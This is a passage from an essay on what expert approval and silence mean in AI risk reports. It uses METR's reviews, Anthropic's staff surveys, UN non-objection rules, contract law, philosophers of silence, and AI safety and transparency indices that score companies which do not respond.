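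| I do not object | A manager who saw the draft | Whether he has any opinion on the risk |

Dr Osei put a novice's chance of success at 10%. When the company sends her the sentence, she agrees that "unlikely" is a fair word for 10%, and signs. She also thinks that 10% is far too high for a product that millions of people will use, but nobody asked her about that. If the report then lists her under "Reviewed and approved by", readers will wrongly assume that she considers the risk low and supports the release, even though the company reported her words correctly.

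A reviewer can also agree with a conclusion but reject the case for it. METR allows for this by rating separately whether a company has presented its information clearly, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees with the claim. METR (2026) could therefore agree with Anthropic about the risk from automated R&D while finding the company's evidence inadequate. A single decision to approve or not would have left out either the agreement or the criticism.

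The remedy is to print above each signature exactly what the person is confirming and the date of the version they saw. The date matters because companies edit reports after experts have approved them. METR (2026) avoided this problem by stating which dated version of Anthropic's sabotage report each of its two reviews covered.

### Who answers for the conclusion

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy Anthropic had when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, staff compiled the evidence about a model's dangerous abilities in a capability report. The report went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether the model was below the threshold and whether to release it. The policy also called for comments from inside and outside the company. The two executives had to share their decision and the comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing a model.

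The executives authorised the decision, while the staff who answered the survey only supplied evidence for it. The board and the Trust received notice, so they could object, but they were not joint signatories. This makes clear who is to blame for a bad decision. But the executives' approval adds little evidence about the model, because they were judging from the same report.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) has more than 100 contributors, but its disclaimer gives ultimate responsibility for the text to its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported the work. Being listed as a contributor therefore means that someone helped to produce the report. Anyone who cites one of its claims as the belief of 100 experts is attributing to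 the contributors a view that some of them may not hold.

Analysts of earthquake risk at nuclear plants require more from their experts. In the 1980s, two large studies of the eastern United States relied on expert judgement but reached very different results for the same sites. American regulators and the power industry sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how such studies should be done. In 1997 the committee concluded that many of the worst pitfalls were procedural rather than technical.

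SSHAC's guidance requires every study to establish who owns each judgement. An expert who owns a judgement has to write down the basis for it, defend it to colleagues who disagree, and accept the final version as her own. In the most elaborate studies, each expert on a panel owns a separate assessment, while in somewhat simpler ones a small team owns one jointly. Peer reviewers then check that the experts followed the process and considered the full range of views, but don't own the result.

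The guidance also distinguishes proponents, who argue for a particular theory, from evaluators, who weigh all the theories that specialists could reasonably defend. An evaluator may have to give some weight to a theory she personally rejects. She is then responsible for a judgement about the state of the field, and it would be a mistake to report that judgement as her private opinion.

An AI company could adopt much of this with little effort. Each member of staff could write half a page explaining their answer and then sign the version the company intends to count. Anyone who hadn't answered would have had nothing to sign, so the gap in Anthropic's survey would have been obvious. But signing reveals names, and employees may be franker when they are anonymous. An outside party could hold the names, as in a coded survey, although colleagues in a small team might still recognise each other's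 arguments.

### What companies can approve in METR's reviews

Outside reviewers also put their names to conclusions, but the company under review may control what they can publish. Anthropic had a veto over METR's review of the February report and could redact sensitive information, though METR could have told readers about any redactions. METR says Anthropic used neither power.

An unused veto can still influence a review, because reviewers who know about it may soften their criticism in advance. METR's published verdict was harsh enough to suggest that this did not happen much. Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report. This was a valuable protection, because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

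When a report is redacted, readers have to take the reviewer's word that nothing important is missing. METR's public report on OpenAI's GPT-5 omitted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Lucas Sato of METR later listed these omissions and said none of them affected the conclusions. Outsiders can't verify that, but a list of the kinds of missing material is much more useful than an assurance alone.

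Companies have more control when they describe an evaluator's findings in their own documents. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, has experts grade AI companies on safety, includes a survey of the companies that covers this practice. OpenAI answered that evaluators can publish freely about tests they run on a released model, but need approval to publish results from before the release. It has the final say over what goes into its system cards, and shows evaluators its summaries so that they can confirm the facts. Google DeepMind also writes its own summaries and has the final say. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not select the survey option of committing to reproduce an evaluator's report without redactions.

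An evaluator who confirms that OpenAI's summary is factually accurate is in the same position as Dr Osei. The evaluator has approved only a few sentences, but readers may think she has approved the whole system card.

METR negotiated more independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the AI systems that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It said it did this as a courtesy and not to seek approval, though it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments.

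| | Review of Anthropic's February report | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Could a company block publication? | Yes | No |
| Could it remove its own non-public information? | Yes, and METR could disclose that it had | Yes, but METR noted this only if it was highly relevant to the conclusions |
| Could it stop the review without the public knowing? | Not easily, because METR could say that the review was under way | Yes, by leaving before it approved any disclosures |
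| What happened? | No redactions | Companies had some supporting details removed |

Removing companies' veto is an improvement, because no company could suppress METR's conclusions about the industry. But letting companies leave unseen creates a new problem. If six companies joined such a review and the two with the worst results dropped out, the public report would cover four companies, and readers would not know that any were missing. METR could publish the number of companies that started, without naming them. However, there are so few leading developers that people might guess the names, and companies might then refuse to join.

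METR acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR depends on good relations with the companies, and says this affected the design of the process and smaller decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. One reader commented below the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does, which seems right as long as participation is voluntary.

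METR was right to say what the courtesy draft was for. Nobody could reasonably claim that a company had endorsed the report just because it sent no comments during that week.

### What it takes to get from silence to agreement

Many organisers are less careful. They circulate a draft with a note such as "If I don't hear from you by Friday, I'll assume you're happy with this", and later report that everyone agreed. When a recipient says nothing, the argument that she agrees goes like this:

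1. She received the text.
2. She understood it.
3. She was free to object.
4. She knew that silence would count as agreement.
5. She had reason to speak if she disagreed.
6. She said nothing, so she agrees.

Each premise rules out a different reason she might have stayed silent without agreeing: she was on holiday, misread the threshold, feared for her promotion, thought the email was for information only, or assumed a colleague would raise the same point.

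If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This is the chance that the argument applies to her, not the chance that she agrees, because someone who never opened the email may agree anyway. If the argument doesn't apply, the company has to estimate her view in some other way, for instance from how people with different opinions tend to respond.

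Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion is slightly too strong. She may have no opinion, or she may disagree mildly and not think it worth a dispute. The premises support only "she does not object strongly enough to say so", which is the weakest of the five meanings a signature can have.

### Non-objection rules among diplomats

Diplomats have a formal procedure for treating silence as agreement. In March 2020, when the pandemic kept the United Nations General Assembly from meeting, its members agreed on a non-objection rule. The Assembly's president would circulate a draft decision and give states at least 72 hours to respond. If no state objected by the deadline, the draft was adopted, but a single objection would stop it.

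States did object, as when Britain broke the silence in June 2020 on a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, on behalf of six countries including India and the United States. The countries disliked a phrase they associated with the Chinese leadership, and the Assembly's members had to negotiate further. Such objections make silence on other drafts more informative, because they show that states can object and that objecting has an effect.

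The premises for treating silence as agreement hold unusually well in diplomacy. Drafts go to official missions whose job is to read them. The members chose the rule themselves, so they know what silence means, and each has the same power to block a text. They also have a strong reason to object when they disagree, because a government that stays silent joins a consensus that others can later cite against it.

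Even so, a small mission may struggle to examine every draft in 72 hours, and a poor country may not want to offend a donor. A government may also accept a text it dislikes in return for a favour elsewhere. The procedure shows that no state was willing to block the decision, which is all the Assembly needs to act, but not that all 193 governments believe the text.

### The horse that nobody bought

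English contract law starts from the opposite presumption. In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man wanted to buy his nephew's horse, but they had misunderstood each other about the price. The uncle offered to split the difference and wrote that if he heard no more, he would consider the horse his at £30 15s. The nephew did not reply, but he told Bindley, the auctioneer selling his farm stock, to keep the horse out of the sale. Bindley sold it by mistake, and the uncle sued him.

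The uncle lost. The court held that he had no right to impose a sale on his nephew by making him write back to refuse it. The nephew had never told his uncle that he accepted, so the horse did not belong to the uncle when Bindley sold it.

The nephew apparently did agree, so the uncle had read his silence correctly, but he still had no contract. The law was protecting people from having to answer every offer they receive, which is a different aim from finding out what they think. Likewise, a researcher may correctly infer an expert's belief from her silence and still have no right to report that she approved.

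Courts do treat silence as acceptance in some circumstances:

- **The parties have dealt this way before.** In *Hobbs v Massasoit Whip Co.* (1893), a Massachusetts supplier had several times sent eel skins to a whip maker, which had accepted and paid for them. When the company kept a further batch for months without a word, the court held that it could be liable for the price.
- **Someone knowingly takes a benefit.** A homeowner who watches a gardener work, knowing that he expects payment and having had a chance to stop him, may have to pay.
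- **The silent person set the rule.** In *Re Selectmove*, an English tax case from the 1990s, the Court of Appeal suggested that silence could count if the person receiving an offer had said that it would. She would then have undertaken to speak up if she did not want an agreement.

The last exception explains why a non-objection rule can be fair among diplomats but unfair in an email to staff. Panel members who vote to treat silence as approval have taken on a duty to speak. A manager who announces on Wednesday that silence until Friday means approval is in the uncle's position. Past dealings could help the manager, but only if people had previously objected when they disagreed and had known that the company was treating their silence as approval.

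### Philosophers on silence

Philip Pettit argued in the 1990s that freedom of speech gives silence a meaning it would otherwise lack. When people can safely object to a remark and don't, their silence can express approval, but it expresses nothing if the police would arrest them for objecting.

Sanford Goldberg goes further and claims that listeners in a conversation are entitled to read silence this way unless they have reason not to. He regards conversation as a cooperative activity. If a colleague tells a meeting that the model failed a test, and you know that it passed, your silence lets everyone leave with false beliefs about the test and about what you think. Goldberg holds that you are therefore under pressure to signal your disagreement, and that others may rely on you to do so. Listeners lose this entitlement if the exchange isn't really a conversation, or if something else explains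 the silence better.

Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, replies that something else usually does explain it. She gives five kinds of reason:

- People ration their objections, because colleagues stop listening to someone who objects to everything.
- People with little power may find it costly or useless to object, as prisoners do with guards.
- Personalities and cultures differ in how readily people object.
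- Silence has many functions, and can convey dissent as well as assent.
- People are often tired, busy or thinking about something else.

Goldberg can treat all of these as exceptions. Lackey answers that exceptions should be unusual, while these are a normal part of life, and that the people present often can't tell which one applies. She says she hardly knows when members of her own family are preoccupied. A rule with so many exceptions that are so hard to detect gives little guidance about any particular silence.

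Goldberg has also weakened his claim. The version Lackey criticised says that silence indicates acceptance. In Goldberg's 2020 book, quoted in *Conversational silence reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024), the listener is entitled to expect only that a silent audience "has not rejected" what was said. This is easier to defend, because a person who has no view hasn't rejected anything, but Klieber still disputes it as a universal rule. The weaker claim is also of little use in a risk report, since the company wants to say that its experts agreed.

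Lackey's argument seems stronger than Goldberg's for workplaces, where differences in power are built in. A draft that a manager sends to forty people may not count as a conversation, in which case Goldberg's entitlement would not apply. But Lackey's point about hidden reasons is weaker where an organiser can ask people why they were silent.

### Employees who answer their employer

For employees, the most doubtful premise is that they are free to object. Their employer decides their pay and promotion, and at an AI company they may also own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. Even without any threat, an employee may keep quiet because she wonders whether her manager will remember who held up the launch.

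Whistleblowing policies help with only part of this. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had expanded its reporting channels in February 2026, and had added a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. But an engineer who says there is a 60% chance that a model has crossed a threshold is giving an unwelcome opinion rather than reporting a violation, so policies written for people who report misconduct may not protect her.

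She may also have had less reason to speak than it seems. An employee who expects the company to release the model whatever she says gains nothing by objecting, and loses some goodwill that she may need later. If forty people received the draft, each may think that someone better qualified will object.

Employees often don't know that their silence will count as agreement, particularly when the organisers decide how to treat non-replies only after the deadline. They may also misunderstand the text, as several of Anthropic's staff apparently did when they misjudged what the threshold in the Opus 4.6 survey meant. Organisers can easily check only whether employees received the text, and an email log shows that it arrived, not that anyone read it.

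A company can fix most of this by having someone with no stake in the release ask for a one-click reply, with the options "agree", "disagree", "no opinion" and "have not read it". It can still set a deadline if needed, so that one absent person can't block a decision, and report the result as "12 agreed, 1 disagreed and 7 did not reply". It could also publish past cases in which an objection changed a report. Staff would then have some evidence that objecting is safe and worth the effort, and outsiders would have a better reason to take the remaining silence seriously.

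### Companies that don't answer

Organisations that rate companies also have to decide how to treat those that don't respond. The Future of Life Institute emailed its latest survey to nine companies in April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had not missed a survey since the first edition.

The institute still graded all nine companies, using public documents and news reports. One of its ten indicators on information sharing was whether a company took part in the survey, and it recorded "None received" there for the four that did not respond. The grading panel had seven outside experts, who could weight the indicators as they saw fit, though not all of them graded every area.

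All five companies that responded received higher overall scores than the four that didn't, with averages of 1.83 and 0.58 on a scale where an A is 4. That gap is weak evidence that not responding lowers a company's score, because companies with good practices have more reason to describe them. Z.ai responded and scored 0.88, barely above the 0.87 of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't respond. For information sharing, Z.ai got the same D as Alibaba Cloud and xAI. The direct penalty for not responding therefore seems small.

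A company that responds can still leave gaps, since the instructions allow it to skip difficult or inconvenient questions. In an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Z.ai had chosen "Prefer not to answer" when asked whether it had a whistleblowing policy, as it had in the institute's summer 2025 survey under the name Zhipu AI. In 2026, Z.ai and Google DeepMind both answered "No changes since last year". That answer was informative from Google DeepMind, which had previously pointed to a public code of conduct, but it left unclear whether Z.ai had a policy.

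The 2026 index nonetheless states that Z.ai has no clear whistleblowing channel, and recommends that it establish and publicise a policy. Z.ai's survey answers show only that it has not described a policy. The panel had other evidence to consider, though, and the statement may well be correct.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have run since 2023, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) relied on reports that companies submitted about themselves. If a company did not explicitly say that it met an indicator, it scored zero on that indicator. Some companies asked to have indicators marked "Not Applicable" because of their business model, but the scoring did not allow this.

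For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched for the information themselves, with help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. The average score was about 41 out of 100, excluding the ten companies that were contacted but not scored. If those ten had averaged 15, like the three lowest scorers, the average for all 23 would have been about 30.

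Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to the effort those companies put in. OpenAI submitted a report and Anthropic did not, but Anthropic still disclosed enough to score on nearly every indicator where OpenAI scored, and on others as well.

### Should silence score zero?

One reason to score a missing answer as a missing practice is fairness to companies that answer honestly. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The institute found no information on this point for xAI. If graders ignored missing answers, xAI would look better than OpenAI because it had said less.

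A penalty also gives companies a reason to answer. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that this can lead all but the worst company to speak up. Suppose five companies deserve scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and readers assume that each silent company deserves the average score of the silent group. If all five are silent, readers assume 50, so the companies at 90 and 70 speak up. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the company at 50 speaks up. The average is then 20, so the company at 30 speaks up too. Only the company at 10 stays silent, and readers correctly assume that it deserves a 10.

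This works only if answering is easy and low-risk, and readers can verify the answers. The Future of Life Institute says that it can't independently verify companies' claims, so the company at 10 might claim to deserve 90. Some answers are also risky to give. Companies rarely say how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, perhaps because the details would help thieves. The institute looks at how companies assess the security risks of their models instead of grading that spending.

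The main objection to scoring silence as zero is that a company may be silent about something it does well, or that doesn't apply to it. For example, the transparency index's researchers used only public information in 2023, and most companies scored badly on how they treated the people who produce their training data. When companies submitted reports in 2024, several clarified that they used no such labour. On average, companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. The companies had become more transparent, but their practices may not have changed.

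Whether zero is the right score therefore depends on what the index measures. In a transparency index, zero is correct almost by definition for any indicator that applies, because a company that says nothing has disclosed nothing. In a safety index, a zero requires a further inference from "we found no evidence of this practice" to "the company does not do this". The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation.

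Graders could show how much depends on that inference by reporting a range. Suppose an index asks 20 questions about safety practices. One company answers all of them, with 12 yeses and 8 noes. Another answers only 10, with 9 yeses and 1 no.

| Treatment of missing answers | Company that answered all 20 | Company that answered 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as "no" | 60% | 45% |
| Leave them out | 60% | 90% |
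| Show the full range | 60% | 45% to 95% |

The open company scores higher if missing answers count as "no", but the secretive one scores much higher if they are left out. This range of scores shows that nobody outside the secretive company knows which is safer. An index could publish the range for safety practices and grade openness separately, so that a company is still marked down for not answering but nobody has to guess what its silence means.
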